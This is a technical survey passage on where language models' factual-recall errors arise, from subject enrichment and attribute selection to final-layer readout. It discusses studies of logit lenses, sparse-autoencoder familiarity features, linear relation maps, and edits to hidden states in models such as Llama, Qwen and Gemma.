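### Training the two steps separately

Yu and colleagues also tried to repair both steps. They fine-tuned each model on questions it had answered wrongly, using the loss

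L + λ [ −Σ log p_m(y) − Σ log ( p_a(y) / p_a(y′) ) ]

L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, y is the right answer and y′ is the wrong answer the model gave. The probabilities p_m and p_a come from applying the logit lens to feed-forward and attention outputs, and each sum runs over a chosen range of layers. The first sum rewards a higher probability of "Canberra" in the feed-forward outputs, and the second rewards a higher probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" in the attention outputs. The number λ sets the weight of these two terms.

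The test questions were paraphrases of the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-2 answered 47.6% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 82.3%. On the paraphrases, Pythia and GPT-J scored 9.0 and 9.4 percentage points higher than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, the gains ranged from 3.7 to 11.2 points.

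These gains are useful but don't confirm the diagnosis. The training supplies the right answers, so it can teach a model facts that weren't in its weights. Yu and colleagues also report results only for the two extra terms together, so it's unclear whether the feed-forward term repairs enrichment errors specifically.

A comparison with DoLa is more informative about the stages. DoLa is a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of early and late layers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't add facts. With Llama-2, it nearly matched ordinary fine-tuning on TruthfulQA (43.4% against 44.1%) but fell far behind on Natural Questions (27.0% against 41.8%). Yu and colleagues conclude that many errors on Natural Questions come from insufficient knowledge of the subject. That is plausible, but TruthfulQA also lists the right answer among the options, so a model only has to recognize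 it.

### Newer and larger models

These models are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021, and Llama-2 and Pythia from 2023), but the general route from subject to answer seems to have survived in at least some later models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on two sizes of Gemma 2 and found a similar route, in which early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token and later heads move the relevant attributes to the answer position.

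But the balance between components can differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but reports that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention. In those models, a rule that examines only feed-forward outputs could misclassify a successful lookup as an enrichment error. Llama-2's error shares therefore may not apply to current models.

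*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides evidence about wrong answers in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). It asked them, for instance, for the last letter in the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, and put filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Filler has no content, but it gives the model extra positions in which to compute. On letter questions like this one, including some about chemical elements, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%.

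To answer, a model has to recall the capital and then find its last letter. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the capital at every filler position in the upper half of the network. They subtracted each token's average score across questions, added up what remained, and checked whether either of the top two words matched the capital's name in English or Chinese. The table gives their results with ten dots of filler.

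| Model | Capital decoded when the answer was right | Capital decoded when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.3% of 218 questions | 47.9% of 144 questions |
| Kimi K2 | 57.5% of 261 questions | 41.6% of 101 questions |

The capital appeared less often before wrong answers than before correct ones, as lookup failures would cause. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0 to 21 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 and about 5 to 27 for Kimi K2. The evidence is therefore borderline for DeepSeek V3 and clearer for Kimi K2.

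But most of these errors probably weren't lookup failures. If every right answer required recalling the capital, and the decoder is equally good at finding a recalled capital for right and wrong answers, then DeepSeek V3 recalled the capital before 47.9/58.3, or about 82%, of its wrong answers, and Kimi K2 before about 72%. Those errors would have to come from a later step, such as picking out the letter. The estimate is crude, since a model can also guess the last letter without knowing the capital.

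On other tasks, recall doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When Brauer and colleagues asked for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the decoder found both numbers more often before wrong answers than before right ones, at 55.4% against 34.0% in DeepSeek V3. The sum appeared among the top two numbers in 2.0% of wrong cases and 21.7% of right ones. The models had retrieved both facts but failed to add them. Both atomic numbers appeared more often before wrong answers partly because an absent sum leaves more room for them at the top of the list.

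The capitals result is ambiguous in two ways. Brauer and colleagues do not describe checking whether the models knew the capitals when asked directly, so some may never have been in the weights. They also decoded the filler positions but not the hidden state at "Haryana". A capital could have been present there but not passed on, which would make the error a selection failure.

A simpler task, with questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", reduces the first problem because it used only facts that the model had stated correctly at least three times out of four when asked alone. DeepSeek V3's hidden states still yielded the fact less often before wrong answers (72.0%) than before right ones (80.6%). Absent facts can't easily explain that gap, which suggests that a model can fail to retrieve in one question a fact that it retrieves reliably in another. However, the number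 given in the question can also displace the fact from the top of the list.

### Familiar subjects and missing facts

When a lookup fails, the model could decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Whether it declines seems to depend partly on a separate signal for whether the subject is familiar.

Ferrando and colleagues found such signals with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

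x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is its activation, b is a constant vector, and most activations are zero. Researchers often call these directions features.

*Do I Know This Entity?* tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. It labelled a subject known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the cases in between. It then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by how much more often the feature was active at the last token of known subjects than of unknown ones, and reversed the comparison to find features that indicate an unknown subject. The best features worked for all four types of subject and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The first was also active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and the second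 on the invented *20 Angry Men*.

Steering with these features changed the model's behavior. Strengthening the unfamiliar-subject feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the familiar-subject feature slightly lowered the refusal rate. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the steered model made up an answer. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is far from normal conditions, but Ferrando and colleagues compared them with random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

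The features also affect the recall mechanism. The attention heads that extract attributes attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unfamiliar-subject feature reduced that attention even when the subject was well known. If this feature activated wrongly at "Australia", the model could successfully look up "Canberra" in the subject's state but fail to output it because the extraction heads attended elsewhere.

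A model can make confident errors when it fails to refuse a question it can't answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a refusal circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and is switched off by features for known subjects. A name such as "Michael Jordan" activates these features, which lets the model answer. The name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, may be familiar enough to do the same even when the model lacks the particular fact the question asks for. The model then outputs whichever token scores highest and presents it as fact.

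Familiarity depends only on the subject, but whether a fact is stored also depends on the relation. Ferrando and colleagues' labels also apply to the subject as a whole, since a player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it would get a third wrong. Australia is a very familiar subject, so a familiarity signal would probably allow an answer about its capital even if the lookup had not found Canberra.

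Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict whether a particular answer will be right. They used questions that the chat models didn't refuse, and examined the hidden state just before the answer began. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732, so the hidden state held some information about an error before the model wrote the first word. In ordinary text, this feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

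## Selecting the attribute that was asked for

Suppose the lookup has worked, and the state at "Australia" encodes Canberra, Sydney, the dollar and kangaroos. If the prompt begins with "Australia", that state is the same whatever question follows, because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Later computation has to select "Canberra" for one question and "dollar" for another. Many of the errors that Yu and colleagues classed as extraction errors probably arise at this step.

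### One linear map per relation

For many relations, the route from subject to answer is close to a single affine function, as Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, discovered:

o ≈ β W_r s + b_r

Here s is the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final state at the answer position. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r depend on the relation but not on the subject. The factor β is greater than 1 because the matrix alone tends to underestimate changes in the output. Questions about Australia's capital and its largest city use the same s but different matrices. If s is the sum of a part that encodes Canberra and a part that encodes Sydney, the matrix for "capital of" has to preserve the first part's effect on o and remove the second's.

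Hernandez and colleagues calculated the matrix from the model itself. For eight examples of a relation, they measured how fast each number in o changes with each number in s, and averaged the results. They then applied the map to other subjects and checked whether its top token matched the model's. For 48% of the 47 relations, the map recovered the answers for most subjects. Maps built on the subject's starting embedding did much worse, so the method depends on enrichment.

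They also ran the maps backwards. To change the answer for Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar, they calculated the change in s that the map would convert into "guitar", added it to the state, and let the model continue. This makes the maps more than a probe result, because the edit can change the answer only if the model's own later layers respond to it.

Some relations, including company to CEO, had no good map. The maps also don't show what happens when the model answers incorrectly, because Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that it answered correctly.

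When a linear map predicts the model's answers poorly, the model may be selecting the attribute nonlinearly, or the subject's state may barely contain it. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for the second explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for capital cities matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, and the map for a person's father 7.5%. They built a decoder from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a subject in the gap, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the maps' accuracy, although the decoder had no information about the relation.

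A linear map tends to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state. The decoder put the right capital in its top five for 42% of 24 countries, and the right father for 1% of 942 people. It also found the largest city for 42% of the countries. In most countries the capital is also the largest city, so these results don't show whether the state represents the two relations separately.

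Prominence is only part of the explanation. The map for fathers did 38 percentage points worse than the decoder's score predicted, and Rohweder and colleagues link this gap to the hundreds of possible answers. A high match rate can also be trivial. When asked where someone studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could often match it without identifying any university.

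### Adding evidence from the subject and the relation

An affine map summarizes what the later layers do together. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied the individual components, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The final state is a sum of the components' outputs, so multiplying an attention head's output by the unembedding matrix shows how much that head adds to each token's score. They also split each head's contribution according to the tokens it attended to.

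Some heads attended mostly to the subject and extracted its attributes, regardless of which attribute the prompt asked for. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head raised the score of "basketball". Other heads attended mostly to the relation and raised the scores of many possible answers. For "has the capital city", they promoted much the same cities whichever country the prompt named. A third group of heads did both. The feed-forward layers at the last token also raised the scores of many answers of the right type.

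No component has to identify the answer alone, because the right answer is the one that both kinds of evidence support. Invented contributions for Australia show how this works:

| Source of the contribution | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Australia" | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention to "capital", and feed-forward layers | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The subject's contribution is highest for Sydney, and the relation's contribution doesn't distinguish Canberra from Ottawa, but Canberra has the highest total. If the relation's contribution shrank to a third, Canberra would score 5 and Sydney about 5.3, so the model would answer "Sydney".

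In that error, information about both cities reaches the answer position, and the model never makes a discrete choice between them. The error would count as an output failure if a sensitive decoder detected Canberra there, but as a selection failure if a stricter decoder missed it. On the additive account, the difference between these two failures is therefore a matter of degree.

Chughtai and colleagues didn't observe such errors. They used a small handwritten dataset and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it usually ranked first. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

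### Facts stored as sums of attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of selection, in which the subject's vector holds the facts and the feed-forward layer only picks among them. The paper considers N subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs every subject with a different attribute, but all relations draw their attributes from the same pool. The same token can therefore be right for one question about a subject and wrong for another. For example, "Sydney" is the right answer for Australia's largest city but the wrong one for its capital.

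In their construction, the subject's embedding is a sum with one term per relation:

s = P₁a₁ + P₂a₂ + … + P_R a_R

Here a_r is a code for the subject's attribute under relation r, and P_r places that code in a block of coordinates reserved for r. Australia's vector would have Canberra's code in the "capital" block, Sydney's in the "largest city" block and the dollar's in the "currency" block.

The feed-forward layer then acts as a set of switches. One simple way to build a switch is

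output = max(0, x + 10q − 10)

where x is a number between 0 and 10 from one of the blocks, and q is 1 if the question asks for that block's relation and 0 otherwise. If x is 3, the switch outputs 3 when q is 1 and 0 when q is 0. A question about the capital opens only the "capital" block, and the layer needs no information about Australia in particular.

Each block needs a length proportional to log N to tell N attributes apart, because N codes of that length can be nearly perpendicular. With R blocks, the embedding needs a dimension of order R log N. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that d = 6R log N + 1 is enough when combined with a feed-forward network whose width is also of order R log N. Attention can select the attribute instead, using one head per relation.

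This saves parameters only in the feed-forward layer. The total is similar to that of a key-value memory, because the embedding table has a row for every subject and so holds about N × R log N numbers. The model now stores the facts in embedding rows that it looks up by token, instead of in weights that it multiplies with every input.

### A frozen layer that serves new facts

To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, or 65,536 facts, the models learned every fact using 128 dimensions, far fewer than the roughly 800 the theorem's formula requires. At that size, the embedding table has eight numbers per fact.

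A second set of models had fixed random subject embeddings, as in the memories that Nichani and colleagues analysed, and needed at least 512 dimensions for the same facts. In another experiment, with eight relations, the required dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were trained. With fixed embeddings and a feed-forward layer of fixed width, the dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

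For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attributes and tested it on held-out subjects. In models with enough dimensions and trainable embeddings, the maps were almost perfect. The researchers then used the maps to change a single attribute in a subject's vector. The model's answer about that attribute usually changed to match, while its answers about the subject's other attributes stayed the same.

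The most direct evidence that the layer selects attributes rather than storing facts comes from a test with new facts. Dugan and colleagues had replaced a fact-storing layer and kept the rest of the model, but here the researchers did the reverse. They froze the trained model and rewrote only the subject vectors to encode new random facts for every subject. Each new vector was the shortest one from which the existing linear maps would return the subject's new attributes.

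Without retraining, the frozen layer answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. If it had memorized the old facts, its accuracy should have been at chance, about 1 in 4,096. The same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in the models with fixed random embeddings, because their weights held the facts and rewriting the subject vectors couldn't replace them.

Selection takes more capacity when a question chains relations, as in "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" One-step questions about 16 relations require 16 attributes in the subject's vector. To answer two-step questions in one pass by selection alone, the model needs room in that vector for 256 answers, one per pair of relations. Otherwise, it needs a feed-forward layer wide enough to look up each subject and relation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that writing out the intermediate answer avoids both requirements,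 because the model can then fetch the next subject's vector from the table. In their experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that wrote out the steps answered four-step questions almost perfectly, while accuracy without them fell sharply as the chains grew longer.

### Errors when the dimensions run out

With too few dimensions, the blocks must overlap, so selecting one also lets through part of the others, and the layer returns a mixture of the subject's attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this prediction by training models too small for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations and classifying all of the models' errors.

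The researchers looked for three patterns in the model's errors. The model might return another attribute of the right subject, such as Sydney for Australia's capital. It might return the requested attribute of one of the ten subjects with the most similar vectors, such as Wellington if New Zealand's vector is close to Australia's. Or it might return one of the ten attributes whose vectors are closest to the right answer's.

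| Embeddings | Dimensions (d) | Accuracy | Errors giving another attribute of the subject | Errors giving a similar subject's attribute | Errors giving a similar attribute | Median rank of the right answer in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Trained | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Trained | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Trained | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
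| Trained | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
| Fixed, random | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Fixed, random | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answers | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

Between 24 and 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of errors were other attributes of the right subject. At 48 dimensions, when the model was wrong, the right answer had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096. The model gave 36% of its probability to the right answer and 34% to the subject's other 15 attributes, the kind of mixture the theory predicts.

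Ravfogel and colleagues argue that this pattern distinguishes their mechanism from a key-value memory. The difference is clear at similar accuracy (84% compared with 39%), but it is one of degree, since even with fixed random embeddings, 39% is about a hundred times the chance rate. A key-value memory can also confuse Australia's capital with its largest city, because the keys for both contain the vector for Australia. We therefore couldn't identify the mechanism from a single answer of "Sydney".

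Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the errors in their trained models resemble those of language models that confuse one capital with another. But in their classification, answering "Wellington" for the capital of Australia is the right relation with the wrong subject, and the corresponding pattern made up only about 3% of the trained models' errors. "Sydney" is a much better example of the common type, because it is a city in Australia but not the capital. They leave the comparison with errors in pretrained models to future work.

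This type of error might be more likely with real facts than with random ones. Sydney is the answer to several other questions about Australia, and leakage from facts that share an answer adds up, just as it does in a key-value memory. In the experiment, each subject's attributes were random, so two relations seldom had the same answer.

### Whether these are encoding or readout errors

These errors fit the definition of a selection failure, but they occur because the subject's vector has too few dimensions. One could reasonably call them encoding errors if adding dimensions makes them disappear, or readout errors because the right answer is in third place.

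In principle, a 48-dimensional vector can hold all 16 of a subject's facts. Choosing one of 4,096 attributes takes 12 bits, so 16 facts take 192 bits, which 48 numbers can store at 4 bits each. But the vector is too small to hold the facts as 16 components that the small feed-forward layer can cleanly separate.

Accuracy and rank alone can't distinguish a crowded vector from a poor selector. One could test a particular model by training a more powerful decoder on the same vectors, given the relation as input, and evaluating it on new subjects. If the decoder recovered the attributes that the model got wrong, the vectors would contain the facts and the model's selector would be too weak. If it failed, the question would remain open, because an unsuccessful probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

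### How much of this holds in pretrained models

A name such as "Miles Davis" spans several tokens in a real model, so no single row of the embedding table can hold the facts about him. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the sum of attributes might form in the middle layers instead. Rohweder and colleagues similarly propose that early layers look up the attributes and later layers select from the enriched state. A key-value memory could then describe the lookup, and a geometric selector the selection that follows.

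Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such sums in five models with between 0.5 billion and about 14 billion parameters. The subjects were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and the language model Claude compiled the facts about them. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the state at the subject's last token to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They then tested each probe on new subjects, with every token in the vocabulary as a candidate answer.

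Performance was measured by averaging 1/rank of the right answer, which would give 0.5 if the right answer always came second. The best layers, about 50% to 80% of the way through the network, scored 0.69 for people and between 0.44 and 0.58 for the other categories. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, restricted to those each model knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

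This is good evidence that many attributes can be linearly decoded from the subject's state, but weaker evidence that the model stores them as a sum. For people, the score was already 0.44 at the embedding layer, before any enrichment. The probe's only input there was the last token of the name, and its predictions may have been based on how the name sounds. Comparing the score with the most common answer doesn't control for this.

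The probes also can't show whether later layers select from the decodable attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their causal evidence comes only from the small synthetic models and that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. The backward edits by Hernandez and colleagues help a little because they changed a pretrained model's answers, but they too involved facts that the model recalled correctly.

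### When the prompt supplies the facts

Putting the facts in the prompt avoids much of the uncertainty about what a model has stored. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* did this with small models. In one task, the prompt stated that KEY1 was "apple" and then that KEY2 was "banana", with filler after each, and asked for KEY1. In another, the prompt gave the same key three values in turn and asked for the first. The answer was always one token from a set of about 50.

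The word "apple" is in the prompt, so the state at that word surely identifies it, and a lookup failure like those for stored facts can't occur. The values also change randomly from prompt to prompt, so a probe can't memorize them. In these respects, the test is cleaner than a probe for capitals.

The researchers divided the errors with a gate margin, calculated from the model's output scores:

gate margin = best score of any candidate − best score of any other token

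A gating error occurs when the gate margin is negative, so the model outputs something outside the candidate set, such as punctuation. A binding error occurs when the model outputs the wrong candidate.

They then trained a linear probe on the state at the answer position and tested it on the binding errors. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, and guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

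| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Right value decoded in binding errors, middle layer | Right value decoded in binding errors, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

In about three quarters of the binding errors on the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, the right value was decodable at the answer position, so these were output failures. This estimate is based on roughly 200 test errors, so sampling error can't explain a result so far above chance.

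But the share falls by almost half when the filler doubles, even though the model then gets every answer wrong. With more filler, more of the errors may be selection failures, in which attention doesn't bring enough of "apple" to the answer position. Or the value may arrive in a form that the linear probe misses. Either way, the 73.9% applies to one condition and isn't a general rate of output failure.

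The split between gating and binding errors also depends on the filler. In the main experiments, the filler repeated the competing value 12 times, which makes the model more likely to choose it. In the run that measured this split for the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, 65% of Qwen's errors were binding errors. When the filler was one repeated token instead, 79% were gating errors.

In another task, the prompt gave a single key once and then repeated a decoy. The model ranked the right value above all other candidates in 90.7% of trials but answered correctly in only 24.0%, because a token outside the candidate set usually scored higher. In those errors, the right value can be identified from the output scores without a probe.

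The researchers also patched activations from successful runs into failed ones, over the last eight layers. Outputs from several late attention layers moved the margin towards the right value, while outputs from some late feed-forward layers moved it away. Since the patched outputs came from successful runs, the negative effect means that these feed-forward layers pushed the margin away from the right value more strongly when the model succeeded. The direction of the patch therefore doesn't support the study's conclusion that these layers corrupt the binding. The effect would fit the finding by McGrath and colleagues that late feed-forward layers normally lower the top answer's score.

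Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens fixed most errors. With 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the two-key task, and from 0% to 76.3% on the first-value task. But one instruction-tuned Llama model with 2,048 filler tokens improved only from 0% to 0.3% on the first-value task. The researchers attribute this to gating errors, which another copy of the value can't fix.

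This repair shows that distance matters. Like other repairs that supply the answer, it does not show which stage had failed. The researchers designed two controls, one with an irrelevant statement in the same format and one with the wrong value, but reported results only for the correct restatements. The result also provides little evidence about the Canberra example, where the model has to recall a stored capital that appears nowhere in the prompt, so attention has no earlier copy to retrieve.

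### Two recurrent memories

Storage and readout are easier to tell apart in recurrent networks, because these networks carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained networks with about 78,000 parameters to remember pairs of tokens among noise. Some never learned the task and stayed at about 3% to 14% accuracy. A linear decoder given the right stored key still recovered 52.3% of the values from these networks' memory, but only about 5% when given another pair's key.

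These networks had stored about half of the pairs in a recoverable form but hadn't learned to read them out. However, the decoder had an advantage because it used each key exactly as the network had written it to memory, while the network had to form its own query. In networks that learned the task, the same decoder recovered 88% to 98% of the values.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found a failure of storage instead. They asked two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, for one number from a long phonebook. The question came before the phonebook, so the models needed to keep only one entry, but they often failed. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks. With professions instead of numbers, probes also recovered the answer from the memory more accurately when the prompt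 included this word.

Mamba models use gates to control how strongly each token changes the memory. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from a run with the extra word into a run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the extra word. Increasing those gate values further made retrieval nearly perfect. Without the extra word, the information that an entry mattered reached the gates only after some of the layers that needed it had already updated their memory.

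## Turning the final hidden state into a token

After the last layer, the hidden state at the colon in "What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" is a fixed list of numbers. The model then only normalizes it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token, and picks the token with the highest score. If "Sydney" scores highest, the matrix might make it impossible for any state to rank "Canberra" first, but more likely the state doesn't point far enough towards "Canberra". Too little information about the answer may have reached the colon, or the last layers may have lowered the score for "Canberra".

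### Scores, support and margins

A token's score is the product of two factors:

z(v) = h · w(v) = [h · u(v)] × ‖w(v)‖

Here h is the final state after normalization, w(v) is token v's vector in the unembedding matrix, and u(v) is that vector scaled to length 1. Ruscio and Thompson call h · u(v) the token's support. The length ‖w(v)‖ is fixed after training, so only the support changes from one prompt to the next.

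In an invented example, Canberra's vector is (1, 0), Sydney's is (0.5, 1), and the final state is (1, 2). Canberra scores 1 and Sydney scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the margin is −1.5 and the model outputs "Sydney". Because the two vectors have a positive dot product, moving the state one unit in Canberra's direction raises Canberra's score by 1 and Sydney's by 0.5.

### What the output matrix can't express

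The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its final state. It computes each token's score as the dot product of that state with the token's own list of 4,096 weights. In a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token's score, at most 4,096 columns can therefore vary independently, and all the others are weighted sums of those. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2018) argued in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that this limit on the table's rank restricts which next-word probabilities a language model can express.

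Low rank matters less for factual questions, because the right answer only has to score highest, which is possible even in two dimensions. If 32,000 token vectors of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, each token scores highest when the state points in the same direction as its vector. But with a state of length 1, that token's score is only about 0.00000002 higher than its neighbours', so a tiny error in the state could change the answer.

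A badly placed vector is a more serious problem. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). For a state (x, y), their scores are 2x, 2y and x + y. The third score is always the average of the other two, so it can tie for the highest but never exceed both. The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the region that the other vectors enclose, like the value 2e between e and 3e in the earlier example. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) described this problem in *Stolen Probability*. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) found that such tokens are rare in practice.

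If the model prints "Canberra" after any prompt, some final hidden state can rank that token first, so the unembedding matrix doesn't make the token impossible to choose. Since models do print ordinary place names in other contexts, a wrong capital is far more likely to come from the hidden state than from the matrix.

### How often a failed run still contains the answer

Ruscio and Thompson studied the final state in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated the procedure on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. They used 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about subjects of varying popularity that lists alternative names for each answer. Every prompt began with three worked examples, because without them base models often start with filler words instead of the answer. The eight main models answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

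In the paper's analysis, a failure means that the first token of the reference answer didn't have the highest score among tokens containing a letter or digit. This definition counts some correct responses as failures, because a model may start its answer with another accepted name. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, this could apply to roughly 3% to 7% of the failures in the eight main models.

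As before, an answer is readable if a decoder scores it above its decoys, the other answers to the same relation, somewhere in the middle layers. The table shows the share of failures in which the answer was readable with each decoder, and the results of editing the final state.

| Model | Readable: logit lens | Readable: tuned lens | Readable: trained probe | Right first token after the edit | Right full answer after the edit |
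|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 38.5% | 28.1% | 83.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 41.5% | 27.2% | 83.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.3% | 39.3% | 27.8% | 92.2% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 42.5% | 30.2% | 84.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2% | 33.3% | 30.8% | 90.7% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 37.8% | 30.3% | 90.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 40.2% | 29.3% | 89.3% | 33.0% |
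| Mistral-7B | 38.5% | 41.7% | 30.6% | 87.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% | 47.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.0% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 56.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 39.2% | 27.7% | 75.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 73.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.4% | 38.7% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 37.1% |

In the eight main models, 23% to 42% of failures were readable with the logit lens and 33% to 43% with the tuned lens. The share readable with the trained probe was roughly two to three times the share for the random-label control.

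All three decoders agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. In Llama-3.1-8B they agreed on 13.4%, compared with about 4.6% expected from three unrelated decoders with the same individual rates. They therefore pick up some of the same signal, but each also flags many failures that the others don't.

None of these percentages measures how often output failures occur. The decoys never include Sydney, so "Canberra" can count as readable even if it scores below "Sydney" at every layer.

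### Raising the answer's support

The edit in the table sets the right answer's support to a target T:

h′ = h + [T − h · u(a)] u(a)

where a is the first token of the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson used the median support among the model's own correct answers as their main target, so the edit gives a failed answer as much support as a correct one typically has.

Even that may not be enough. In the invented example, Canberra's support is 1. Raising it to 3 changes the state from (1, 2) to (3, 2), which gives Canberra a score of 3 and Sydney a score of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The model still prints "Sydney" because the edit raises both scores. The scores are equal when Canberra's support is 4, so Canberra wins only if the edit raises its support above that. Raising it to 5, for example, changes the state to (5, 2) and gives Canberra a score of 5 and Sydney a score of 4.5.

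One can work out in advance whether the original rival b will stay ahead:

excess = z(b) + [T − h · u(a)] [u(a) · w(b)] − T‖w(a)‖

The first two terms add up to the rival's new score, and the last term is the answer's score. For a target of 3, the excess is 2.5 + 2 × 0.5 − 3 = 0.5, and for a target of 5 it is −0.5. A positive excess means the edit must fail, because the rival still scores higher than the answer. If the excess is negative, the answer scores higher than its old rival, but a third token might still score higher than both.

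At the median target, which the table uses, the edit repaired most failures in the eight main models, while a random change of the same size repaired at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to the level typical of the strongest rivals in correct runs repaired only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. This suggests that the right answer usually had too little support, rather than just losing to one unusually strong rival.

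The success rate depends on the target: in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 31.9% when the target was the lower quartile of support among correct answers, 83.0% at the median and 96.5% at the upper quartile. It also differs between model families. Success rates in the Qwen3 models ranged from 47% to 85% and were lowest in the two smallest models. The excess was positive for 51% of failures in the smallest Qwen3 model and 14% in the largest, compared with 7% to 16% in the main models.

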